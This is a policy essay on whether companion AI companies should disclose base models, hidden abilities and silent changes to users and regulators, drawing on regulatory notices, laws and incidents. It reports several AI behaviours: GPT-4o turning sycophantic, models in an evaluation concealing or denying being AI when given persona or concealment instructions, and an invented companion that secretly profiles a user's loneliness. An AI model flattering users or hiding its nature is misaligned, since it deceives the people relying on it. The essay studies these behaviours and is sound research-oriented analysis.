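# Should companion AI companies disclose hidden abilities, origins and changes to users and oversight bodies?

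## What companion AI companies can keep from users and regulators

A companion AI is a chatbot designed or used to maintain a human-like personal relationship with its user over many conversations. Companies market these products as friends, romantic partners, sources of emotional support or remedies for loneliness. Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI are among the better-known services, and some people use general-purpose assistants this way.

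Estimates of how many people use AI companions vary a lot. In Australia, 8 per cent of children aged 10 to 17 had ever used one, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026) by eSafety, the national online safety regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) cites a Common Sense Media survey figure of 72 per cent for American teenagers. Much of the difference presumably comes from what each survey counted as a companion. eSafety's figure rose to 79 per cent when it included general assistants.

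The company that offers a companion to the public (the operator) knows things about it that users do not, and so does the developer of the underlying language model, which is often a different company. People disagree about how much of this knowledge the operator should have to disclose to users, and how much to oversight bodies (regulators, attorneys general and officially recognised auditors with a duty to check companies).

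### The parts of a companion, and who can see them

A companion AI is built on a base model, a general language model that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. The company that made the base model is the developer. The operator or a third party may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples that changes its tone and habits. The operator also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the character's name, manner and limits. Persistent memory stores information from earlier conversations. Tools connect the model to other software so that it can search the web, make a picture or send a notification.

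When a user types a message, the operator's software typically combines the system prompt, some items from memory, the recent conversation and the new message into one long text, and the model replies to all of it. Filters may check the message before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. The user sees only her own message and the reply.

Services differ, but the usual position is roughly this:

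| Part | What the user sees | What the operator sees | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The replies, and a brand name if the operator gives one | Which model it licensed or downloaded, but often not the training data | The training data and its own test results |
| Further training | Nothing directly | Its own training, but perhaps not what others did earlier | Its own training, but not necessarily what others did after release |
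| System prompt | Normally only the parts the user wrote | All of it | All of it if the model runs on the developer's servers, otherwise nothing |
| Persistent memory | Whatever the app displays | The whole store | Items that travel with a message, if the developer hosts the model |
| Tools | Some of their effects | Every connection | Requests that pass through its servers |

As the gaps in the operator's column show, a company may not know everything about its own product. In October 2025 eSafety sent compulsory notices to the four services named above, asking how many models each used and for their names, version numbers and types. At Nomi, about 67 per cent were commercial models in their original form, 17 per cent were "community" models (fine-tuned and shared by members of open-source platforms) and 17 per cent were proprietary. Character.AI reported 33 per cent proprietary models, 52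 per cent fine-tuned commercial models and 15 per cent community models. Chub AI used only community models and had further trained 56 per cent of them itself.

eSafety points out that an operator using a model from elsewhere may not know what data went into it or how others fine-tuned it. Even a model described as "proprietary" can depend on other companies. Nomi told the regulator that it does no initial training on its proprietary models, so the base models presumably came from somebody else. Chai relies on an outside partner to host one of its proprietary models and run that model's safety mechanisms.

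### Abilities, origins and changes

A companion's origin includes its base model, who made that model, and the data and later training that shaped it. A companion may have more than one origin. Chai reported that 44 per cent of its models were proprietary, 22 per cent were commercial originals and 33 per cent were fine-tuned commercial models. The smallest total that fits these shares is nine models, split four, two and three. By the same arithmetic, Nomi had at least six. Chai also told eSafety that when its system flags a message as inappropriate, it deploys a different model, trained to reply that the message was inappropriate. A user could therefore exchange messages with two models within a minute under the same name and face. It is unclear from Chai's description whether the user learns of the switch.

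The regulator demanded the models' names and versions, but its published chart gives only percentages by type. An Australian parent can learn from the chart that most of Nomi's models are commercial originals, but not whose they are.

A silent change is one that the operator makes to the model, system prompt, memory or tools without telling users. The app can look the same afterwards. A change Nomi made some time after September 2025 shows how this could work. The company added "a hidden, always present, and expanded system instruction" to the "Boundaries" section of every companion, directing the model to reject child sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm. Nomi users can also set their own boundaries, so the company's hidden text appears to sit beside theirs. Few people would object to this instruction, but an instruction to talk users out of cancelling their subscriptions could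 go in the same place, and users would see no difference on the screen.

Origins and changes overlap with abilities, since replacing the base model without notice changes a companion's origin and may give it new abilities. A hidden ability is something the companion can do that its users or overseers do not know about and would not expect. For hidden abilities, it matters a great deal what the company knew. The three examples below are invented.

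Suppose an operator adds a tool that estimates a user's loneliness from her voice and uses the estimate to time subscription offers. The system prompt tells the model to deny any such analysis. A duty to disclose this ability needs little new justification, because the operator is knowingly deceiving its customer, and general consumer protection law already covers deception. In October 2026, eight US states used such laws to sue OpenAI, alleging, among other things, that it had deceived adults, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

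A company can leave an ability out of its help pages without lying about it. For example, its engineers may know that the companion can look up on the web anyone the user mentions by name. A duty to disclose such abilities needs a threshold, since no user needs a notice that the companion can also write poems in Portuguese. The natural test is whether a reasonable user would behave differently if she knew (she might stop typing her sister's full name). A company's lawyers and its users will tend to disagree about where to set the threshold. If a user asks outright whether the companion looks people up, an evasive answer conceals the ability. Utah's SB 452, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, already imposes one duty when a user asks a question, but only when the question is whether AI is in use.

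Finally, a company cannot disclose an ability it does not know about. For example, a base model might have learned from its training data to work out a user's home town from bus routes and turns of phrase, without anyone at the operator ever testing for it. The most anyone can ask is that the company look for such abilities and report what it finds. Companies vary in how thoroughly they look. Chub AI and Nomi, which had seven staff, told eSafety that they had not red-teamed all of their models, meaning that testers had not deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour in every one. eSafety calls testing every model best practice but accepts that operators may lack the skill, budget or people for it.

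"Unknown to the company" is ambiguous when the operator and the developer are different companies. The developer may have documented the town-guessing ability in its own tests, while the operator never read the document. If the law counts only what the operator actually knew, operators have an incentive not to ask the developer what it found.

### What the law requires operators to tell people

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve US states with companion chatbot laws at the start of September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve states require operators to disclose clearly that the user is communicating with an AI and to have a protocol for users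 who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Every state except New York and Rhode Island adds protections for minors, and several bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. Washington requires operators to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors.

New York's Article 47, in force since 5 November 2025, has the plainest notice. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires an operator to notify users clearly and conspicuously, in speech or writing, that "the user is not communicating with a human". The operator must give this notice at the beginning of an interaction, though this opening notice is required no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

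The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, requires an operator to issue a "clear and conspicuous notification" that its chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". An operator whose app is labelled as AI on every screen arguably owes adults nothing further under this clause. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI regardless, with a reminder every three hours. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, replaces those duties towards minors with a wider set of requirements, including a risk assessment of any new or substantially modified companion.

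In the European Union, the corresponding rule is Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current consolidated text. Providers must design systems meant to interact directly with people so that they are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Article 50(5) requires the notice no later than the first interaction.

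The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they list AI companions among the systems that Article 50(1) covers. They also treat a company as the provider of a new system if it modifies another firm's AI system, for instance with new training data, and offers the result under its own name. Many companion operators would fit that description. Article 50 mostly does not cover the developer of the base model, because it does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models.

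None of SB 243, Article 47 or Article 50(1) requires an operator to tell users which base model a companion runs on, what it can do, or when any of this changes. New York's omission of abilities is the oddest, because its legislature plainly had them in mind. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion partly by its retention of information from earlier sessions and its unprompted questions about emotions, and it mentions "emotional recognition algorithms". These abilities help determine which products the law covers, but the notice to users concerns none of them. Besides the definitions and the notice, Article 47 contains only the suicide and self-harm protocol, an enforcement section and a severability clause.

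California's SB 243 requires operators to publish details of their suicide and self-harm protocol and to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on the number of crisis referrals and their protocols for handling suicidal ideation. The statute limits the reports to "only the information listed", so the office will not learn from them which models an operator uses or when it replaced them. An earlier draft would have required third-party audits, but legislators removed that provision before enactment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

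The comparison by Tobey and colleagues describes no duty in the other ten states to disclose base models, abilities or updates, though a survey of common themes could miss an unusual clause in a single statute. When state laws do address abilities, they tend to prohibit them. Connecticut bars operators from offering a companion to minors if the operators could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, and New York's new Article 48 prohibits twelve categories of companion feature for minors from January 2027 (The Indian Express, 2026).

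The one real exception in the EU AI Act is Article 50(3), which requires disclosure of a specific ability: anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it that it is operating. The Act ties emotion recognition to biometric data, so the rule would probably cover the invented companion that detects loneliness in a user's voice, but not one that infers it from typed words. The Commission's reasons for Article 50(1) seem to support more disclosure than the article requires. The Commission wants people to make informed decisions about what a system produces, avoid relying on it too much and calibrate their trust. Knowing that the other party is a machine helps with this up to a point, but the notice does not tell a user of two years that the operator has replaced the model.

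Oversight bodies can learn more than users if they have the power to require answers. eSafety can enforce its notices with civil penalties, and it used these notices to request the names and version numbers of models that users had never seen. But it had to think to ask for these details, and the answers covered only one quarter of 2025.

People who accept this account of the law still disagree about what should follow, and their proposals come down to four positions:

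- Operators should tell users directly about the abilities, origins and changes that matter to them.
- Operators should give oversight bodies the full record and give users a short summary of it.
- The law should keep compulsory disclosure narrow, because wide disclosure costs companies and users more than it gains them.
- The law should restrict what companions can do, since a notice leaves a dangerous ability in place.

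## The case for telling users about abilities, origins and changes

The first argument for telling users directly is that they cannot otherwise give informed consent. People gradually decide what to tell a new friend, based partly on what they know about him, such as who else he talks to, how good his memory is and whether he looks people up online. They can learn most of this by watching him or asking around. A companion's user cannot, because the operator decides what the companion remembers and which tools it has, and can change both overnight. A user who agreed to confide in a program that listens has not agreed to let it search the web for everyone she mentions. She also needs to be asked more than once, because the relationship may last for years and each new ability changes what she is consenting to.

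The organisations that publicly defend disclosure mostly defend narrower forms of it. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a court brief by the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. The institute argues that transparency laws let people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens", but the case is about training data. In *Disclosure by Design* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues argue that an AI system should identify itself as AI whenever a user asks, because people who don't know they are talking to a machine may share sensitive information or trust its advice too much. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their reasoning seems to extend easily to abilities, since a companion's user normally knows that it is a machine but may have no idea what it does with what she types.

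The stakes are also higher than with an ordinary product. Gausen and colleagues point out that a companion needs memory, a consistent personality and emotional responsiveness to work at all. In normal use, it therefore draws out confidences and stores them. They also cite an estimate that therapy and companionship are now the most common use of AI. An undisclosed ability to infer someone's mood would matter little in a weather app, but in a companion it would work on material that the user may not have told anyone else. This argument shows how much users have at stake. Whether they would confide less if the operator told them more is a separate empirical question.

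### Leaving out a material fact

American consumer law already forbids some omissions. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) sets out how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decides what counts:

- There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
- The FTC judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
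- The representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice of the product or conduct regarding it.

The FTC only has to show that the practice would mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers, not that it actually deceived anyone.

Several details of the FTC's test fit companion AI well. If a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the company's claims. An operator that advertises a remedy for loneliness would presumably be responsible for how a lonely person would understand the advertisement. A fact can also be material because it affects how people use a product after buying it. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting oil filters. Telling a companion app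 a secret is also a use of the product, so facts that affect what users choose to tell it could be material too.

The FTC also doesn't ask whether consumers' preferences are objectively justified, and it cites a legal treatise for the view that "more-or-less sentimental considerations" can be material. An operator therefore couldn't dismiss a user's preference for the old model just by showing that the new one scores better on tests.

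But the policy statement sets a large limit: "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." The omission has to make something else misleading, such as a claim in an advertisement or a belief that buyers reasonably hold. Three older cases show how this might apply to a companion's origin. In the first, the FTC found that a dealer misled buyers by selling nearly new cars at close to list price without revealing their earlier use, because buyers would assume there had been no such use. In the second, the FTC dismissed a complaint against Alaska shops that sold unmarked craft goods, because nobody had shown that customers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. In the third, a painkiller company tried to set its products apart from aspirin, and the FTC inferred from this that buyers would care about the true ingredients.

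An operator that advertises "our own AI" while running another company's model is much like the painkiller company. One that never mentions its base model is more like the Alaskan shops, at least until a survey finds that users assume something false. Silent changes are harder to classify. Someone who has talked to the same named character for a year arguably has a reasonable belief that it is still the same underneath, but this is my extrapolation from the doctrine, not settled law.

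An omission that is not deceptive can still be unfair. Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC relied on unfairness when it required sellers of home insulation to disclose a standard measure of performance in their advertising, since buyers otherwise had no common way to compare products. This is probably the better precedent for a general duty to disclose abilities because it binds companies that have made no misleading claim, although the injury would be hard to prove.

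### What happened at Replika and OpenAI

Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, removed erotic role-play in early February 2023. A 47-year-old user named Butterworth, who had "married" his companion, Lily Rose, during a three-year relationship, found out when she started rebuffing him, according to Lincoln Daily News' *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* Luka did not warn users beforehand. About a week later, the administrator of a Facebook group relayed the company's confirmation that it no longer allowed erotic chat, as *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* recounts. In an open letter, one user complained that customers were "speculating in the dark" and dismissed the company's "boilerplate communication about safety", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

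Luka had reasons for the change, but they don't explain why users had to work it out for themselves. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data by 23 February or face a fine of up to €20 million, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, also said the company saw no way to make the experience both unfiltered and safe for everyone, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*.

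The Replika case also fits consumer law best, because people had paid. The blogger giovanh (2023), in *Replika your money or your wife*, complained that customers who bought a year's subscription for $70 in January lost its core feature in February. Users also collected advertisements that they said had promised sexual or erotic content. The FTC presumes that express claims are material and lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices. Some paying users reported receiving refunds, but giovanh wrote that none were automatic and that customers had to dispute the purchase with Apple one by one. The argument is weakest on timing, because if Luka had no plan in January to remove the feature, its advertisements may have been true when they ran.

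In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and rolled the update back because the model had become sycophantic (flattering and too ready to agree). OpenAI said it also edited the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" (quoted in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026). The company explained this publicly afterwards. If it had been required to announce updates, users would have known that something had changed that week, which is useful when a chatbot suddenly becomes enthusiastic about a plan such as quitting a job. The announcement would not have warned them about the flattery, assuming that OpenAI hadn't intended it.

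In September 2025, OpenAI began routing sensitive chats to other models. Like Chai's switch for flagged messages, this shows that a model can change for part of a conversation, not only when a new version is released. Consent seems especially relevant here because the people affected are discussing something sensitive and may have chosen which model to discuss it with. But a technical notice could be very unhelpful to someone in the middle of a crisis. Telling users in advance that the model may change would avoid most of this problem.

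GPT-4o's retirement took longer. OpenAI switched ChatGPT's default from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025 and, after a backlash, temporarily restored the old model for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). In early 2026, OpenAI announced that access through its API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, would end in February. Any operator whose companion used GPT-4o through the API therefore had two months at most to move to a new base model, whether or not it told its users.

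Researchers have studied this case more closely through users' posts under #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users' grief and sense of betrayal. One user, who called the model their "best AI friend", wished for "a chance to say goodbye". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions to the August switch, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and asked for the option to choose the earlier model again. An English-speaking user complained instead that the new version struggled with reasoning.

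*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of posts by theme. Its percentages imply about 57,400 classifiable posts. The largest theme, at 15.3 per cent, was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it, compared with 14.9 per cent for experiences with the model itself. Another theme covered how the transition was handled, including notice periods and the pace of retirement. The company's behaviour was therefore at least as prominent in the posts as the loss of the model. However, the posts came from people who had joined a protest, so they can't show how common these feelings were among all GPT-4o users.

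I don't think users' attachment to a model is a reason to retire it without warning. If anything, attached users need more time. A sceptic could say that the protesters were mourning something that had never existed, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests reading their reaction as grief arising from attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". The paper also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. That makes the attachment a safety concern, which may be a good reason to retire such a model.

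These cases support advance notice of changes much more strongly than disclosure of abilities or origins. None of the four was mainly about a concealed base model. The protesters in August 2025 knew the name of the model they had lost, but they had no warning or choice. The argument for disclosing abilities has to rest mainly on consent and consumer law.

### What users say they want to know

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users about one hidden part of AI systems, the system prompt, after showing them real examples from Anthropic and xAI. About 68 per cent definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, and another 21 per cent said it depended on the situation, such as whether the AI was handling sensitive data or giving legal, medical or financial advice. Only 11 per cent wanted none. The most popular reasons for wanting transparency were trust, seeing what the system can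 do and judging its limitations. The last two are close to the argument for telling users about hidden abilities.

Respondents agreed less on the form. Twenty-seven per cent wanted the full text and 23 per cent preferred a summary, with smaller groups choosing explanations or information on particular topics. They could pick several answers about when to see it: 60 per cent chose first use, 55 per cent chose system updates and 55 per cent wanted it available in the settings. A majority therefore wanted to hear about changes, which none of the main companion laws requires companies to disclose.

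Participants also accepted some arguments against publishing system prompts. Seventy-three per cent considered security risks a valid concern, and 57 per cent said the same about misuse. Their most common personal objections were too much information and impracticality, though more than half saw no reason to keep the prompts hidden from them.

It is unclear how far this applies to companions, because the participants were general AI users whose most common use was learning and education. Companion users might care more because they confide more, or less because they would rather not see the instructions behind the character. Of seven kinds of instruction, participants were least comfortable with those that give the AI a role and identity. "It's weird that it is treated like a role player," one wrote. A companion's system prompt gives the AI a role and identity, so this result offers a hint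 about how companion users might feel.

### Notices and public records

An operator can tell users about an ability or a change with a notice in the app, which costs little and reaches people who would never have thought to ask. But notices are easy to do badly. Gausen and colleagues reproduce the "This is A.I." label on Character.AI as an example of small print that may satisfy a transparency rule without disturbing the immersion, and they note that people stop noticing such labels over time. Under the FTC's policy, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression. Notices also need a threshold, because an operator that edits its system prompt every few days would train users to ignore its announcements if it announced every edit. The FTC's idea of materiality is a reasonable threshold, under which an operator would announce a change if it is likely to affect what users choose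 or do.

Companies can put everything else in a public change log. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models, and Neumann and colleagues used them to show that the instructions on creative writing changed within months from permitting some sexual or violent content to prohibiting graphic versions of it. xAI's public record for its chatbot Grok shows even faster changes. On 9 July 2025, the company deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar instruction, and three days after that it changed other parts of the prompt.

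Few users will read such a log, but journalists and researchers will, and a user who senses that her companion has changed can look up the dates of recent changes. However, a log covers only what the company chooses to include. A log of system prompts would have shown OpenAI's quick fix in April 2025, but not the model update that made the fix necessary.

California already requires one kind of public record. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, makes developers of generative AI post documentation about training data on their websites. Under California's *Civil Code section 3111*, this has to cover twelve items, among them:

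- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types
- whether they include personal information or material under copyright
- when somebody collected the data and when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning artificial data that imitate real data

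The duty applies to systems released since 2022, and applies again before each "substantial modification". California's *Civil Code section 3110* defines this as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can count as a developer, according to Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024). Chub AI does this with many of its models, so it seems to qualify if it serves Californians.

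AB 2013 requires more disclosure about origins than any of the companion laws, but it leaves large gaps. Its twelve items don't include the name of the base model. The duty covers data that "the developer" used for training, so an operator could arguably describe its own fine-tuning examples and omit the far larger body of text used to train the base model. The list also leaves out abilities. If an operator gave its companion a new tool or rewrote the system prompt, that might count as a substantial modification, but the documentation would still describe only training data.

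One purpose of the law is to help people "compare competing systems and services", as quoted in Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*. But the law may not survive in its present form. xAI sued California in late 2025 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute filed its brief supporting the law in July. One of the institute's legal fellows argues in its *Public Needs Greater Transparency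 Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the companies building these systems should not also decide what the public gets to know about them.

### Asking the companion

The remaining option is for the companion to disclose when the user asks. Gausen and colleagues favour this approach for AI status because it preserves immersion until the user wants to break it. They distinguish identity from role. A companion may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because that is a role it can play, but the only true answer to "Are you a human?" is no. They also hope that a model trained to answer honestly will do so wherever a company deploys it, whereas a company can leave out a label.

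The study tested whether six current models would disclose in text that they were AI when asked: GPT-4o (OpenAI), EVI (Hume), Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI), Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (Meta), Qwen3 Next 80B A3B Thinking (Alibaba) and DeepSeek Chat V3-0324. Each model received 20 versions of the question under 35 system prompts, with ten repetitions, for 7,000 cases per model. Some system prompts asked for a helpful assistant, some assigned a persona (such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane), some added an order never to break character, and some told the model never to say it was an AI. GPT-4o graded the answers, and human graders who checked a sample largely agreed with it. Only a clear admission counted as disclosure, so jokes and evasive answers counted as failures.

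As plain assistants, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though Hume's EVI did so much less often. A simple persona cut disclosure from almost 100 per cent to under 50 per cent in most of the text models. An instruction to stay in character reduced it further, and an explicit instruction to conceal being AI brought every model below 1.5 per cent. Disclosure stayed below 25 per cent when the system prompt began with "Always disclose you are AI when asked" but still contained the instruction to conceal.

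The high score for plain assistants is nearly irrelevant to companions, which almost always have a persona. An operator could write an ordinary character description, without meaning to deceive anyone, and create a companion that dodges questions about whether it is an AI or claims to be human. From 2027, Washington's law will require operators to prevent such claims. They could do this with a filter that detects questions about identity and corrects the answer, one of several remedies Gausen and colleagues recommend.

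The test used only single questions in English, whereas a companion's user might ask after months of conversation. The models are also dated. OpenAI was due to withdraw GPT-4o from its API in February 2026, a month before the paper came out. Newer models may well do better, but it would be unwise to assume that companions do without testing them in character.

Questions about its abilities are harder for a model to answer than questions about whether it is an AI. A developer can train a model to admit that it is an AI, because the answer is the same in every app. The developer can't train it to list the tools that an operator will connect next year, so the operator has to list them in the system prompt and keep the list up to date. Neumann and colleagues note, however, that some providers advise companies to have their models decline requests to reveal the system prompt. When asked about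 its origins, a model may also be wrong about which model it is.

Users also have to think of the question. Gausen and colleagues concede that disclosure on request cannot directly help people who never ask, and they suggest public campaigns to encourage asking. Such campaigns could teach everyone the single question "Are you a human?" They are much less likely to work for hidden abilities, since hardly anyone would ask whether a companion times its subscription offers for when they feel lonely unless they already suspected it.

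## The case for full disclosure to oversight bodies and a summary for users

A user who learns that her companion has moved to a new version of a fine-tuned model can do little with that fact, because she has no test results for either version and no way of getting them. A regulator can demand both sets of results from the operator and ask other operators how the same model behaves in their apps. This is the main argument for giving oversight bodies the full record of a companion's abilities, origins and changes, and giving users a short summary of whatever affects their choices.

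Regulators can also keep what they are shown confidential. A system prompt may include the exact phrases that set off a safety filter, and anyone who read them would know what to avoid typing. If prompts and similar details were public, rivals could copy a good prompt or work out who supplies the model. Operators therefore have less reason to oppose showing these details to an official who must keep them private than to oppose publishing them.

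Comparing companies is especially useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a popular base model turns out to encourage users to stop eating. A regulator with a register of which companions use which models could contact every affected operator the same day. Without one, it would have to send out questions and wait for answers, as eSafety did.

Few people argue for exactly this arrangement. The closest thing to a campaign for it is the one behind California's Adam's Law. Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks authored the bill, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office. Supporters of the June draft included Mothers Against Media Addiction and Transparency Coalition.AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The bill also built on a ballot measure that OpenAI and the advocacy group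 Common Sense Media had jointly proposed and then dropped.

Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026) argues that the United States should take a more proactive approach instead of relying on lawsuits after someone has been hurt. It focuses mainly on emotional dependence among users of all ages. People who share this view see reporting to regulators mostly as a way to make companies examine their products before release.

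### China's safety assessments

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the country's first rules on companion AI on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa published a complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and study tools that don't offer such interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures are unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

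A provider has to carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the cyberspace office of its province in any of these situations:

- It launches a companion service or adds related functions to one.
- New technology or a new application causes a major change in the service.
- The service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- The service poses a safety risk that could affect national security or the public interest.
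- Regulators have specified some other circumstance that applies.

Provincial and national offices can also order an assessment. Latham & Watkins reads the measures as requiring the assessment before launch, though they don't specify how many days before. In practice, it would be hard to launch an app without one, because app stores must check an app's assessment and filings when they review it for listing. If something is missing, they must refuse the app, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it.

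The measures don't define a "major change". In the Chinese wording quoted by the law firm Han Kun (2026), the change has to result from "new technologies" or "new applications" (新技术、新应用), so a provider could argue that replacing one language model with a similar one doesn't qualify. The trigger for added functions is broader and has no minimum size, so a new kind of memory or a new tool would probably count.

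The report has to cover the provider's safety measures, its handling of training data, its response to users in extreme distress, and its protections for minors and older people. It must also cover complaints, the repair of serious risks found earlier, and the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service. Just Security notes that emotional dependence, the harm that most concerns the drafters, has no category of its own. The report also doesn't have to name the base model or list the companion's abilities. Providers have to cooperate with inspections, so an official could presumably get both by asking.

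After a provider files its report, the provincial office passes it to other relevant departments. Each year the office reviews the reports on paper and checks the situation they describe. If a provider has skipped an assessment, the office must set a deadline for doing one properly and can inspect the provider's premises. Providers also have to register their algorithms under earlier rules from 2022 and update the registration when things change.

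The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000), or 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's lives or health and harm results. Being removed from app stores or having to suspend the service would be far worse for a large company.

China's biggest AI companies responded to the measures by withdrawing user-built personas, some of which users had modelled on dead relatives. Tencent's Yuanbao shut them down on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Alibaba's Qwen, with about 166 million, followed around 15 July with roughly ten days' notice. Just Security describes the shutdowns as a blunt response to uncertainty about the rules as a whole, so the assessments were probably only part of the reason. Smaller apps kept running, and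 users who moved to them may have ended up with less compliant companies.

The measures require very little disclosure to users beyond safety notices. Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and warn them before closing a service. They don't have to publish any part of the assessment. China's scheme therefore requires fairly demanding disclosure to officials but no summary for users.

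### California's risk assessments and audits

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces Adam's Law as enacted. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to assess risks begins on 1 July 2027. Most of it applies only to operators that allow users under 18. The law exempts universities and colleges that offer a companion purely for educational use, and organisations that offer one only to their own staff.

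From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it makes a new or substantially modified companion available in California. It must consider foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. In a written assessment, the operator summarises the results of any tests for each harm and describes how it ran them. If it used only public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run), it must explain why it did nothing more. It must then take and document reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found. One assessment can cover a group of comparable companions.

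A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". This is close to the definition in AB 2013, California's law on training data, so a rewritten system prompt could qualify here too. But the operator decides whether an update qualifies, and no agency has to approve that decision.

The operator writes and keeps the risk assessment but doesn't have to send it to anyone. It publishes a child safety policy with a high-level description of its protections. Officials may never see the assessment unless there is an investigation.

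Audits are supposed to provide the outside check. An operator needs its first independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first offers a companion to the public if that is later. After that it needs one every two years, and also before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The auditor can see all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, but the operator can ban copying and insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises.

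The results then reach three audiences in different amounts of detail:

- The operator receives the full report and keeps an unredacted copy for as long as the companion is in use, plus five years.
- The attorney general receives a summary within 30 business days, with a statement from a responsible officer of the company that the summary is accurate.
- The public gets a high-level summary on the operator's website within 90 days.

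The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause" and must keep it confidential. The operator can still make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and privacy, but must explain them.

This closely resembles the arrangement that supporters of confidential disclosure want, except that the oversight body also starts with a summary. The June draft went further. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, it would have required annual audits and sent every full report to the attorney general, who could have shared the reports with researchers under confidentiality agreements. The attorney general would also have published a yearly report on the audits. The enacted law includes none of these provisions.

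Until 2032, the audit requirement also exempts operators whose gross revenue in the previous year was below $500 million. A company as small as Nomi is almost certainly far below that. For the first three years, the audits will probably cover only some of the largest technology companies, and only where their assistants count as companions.

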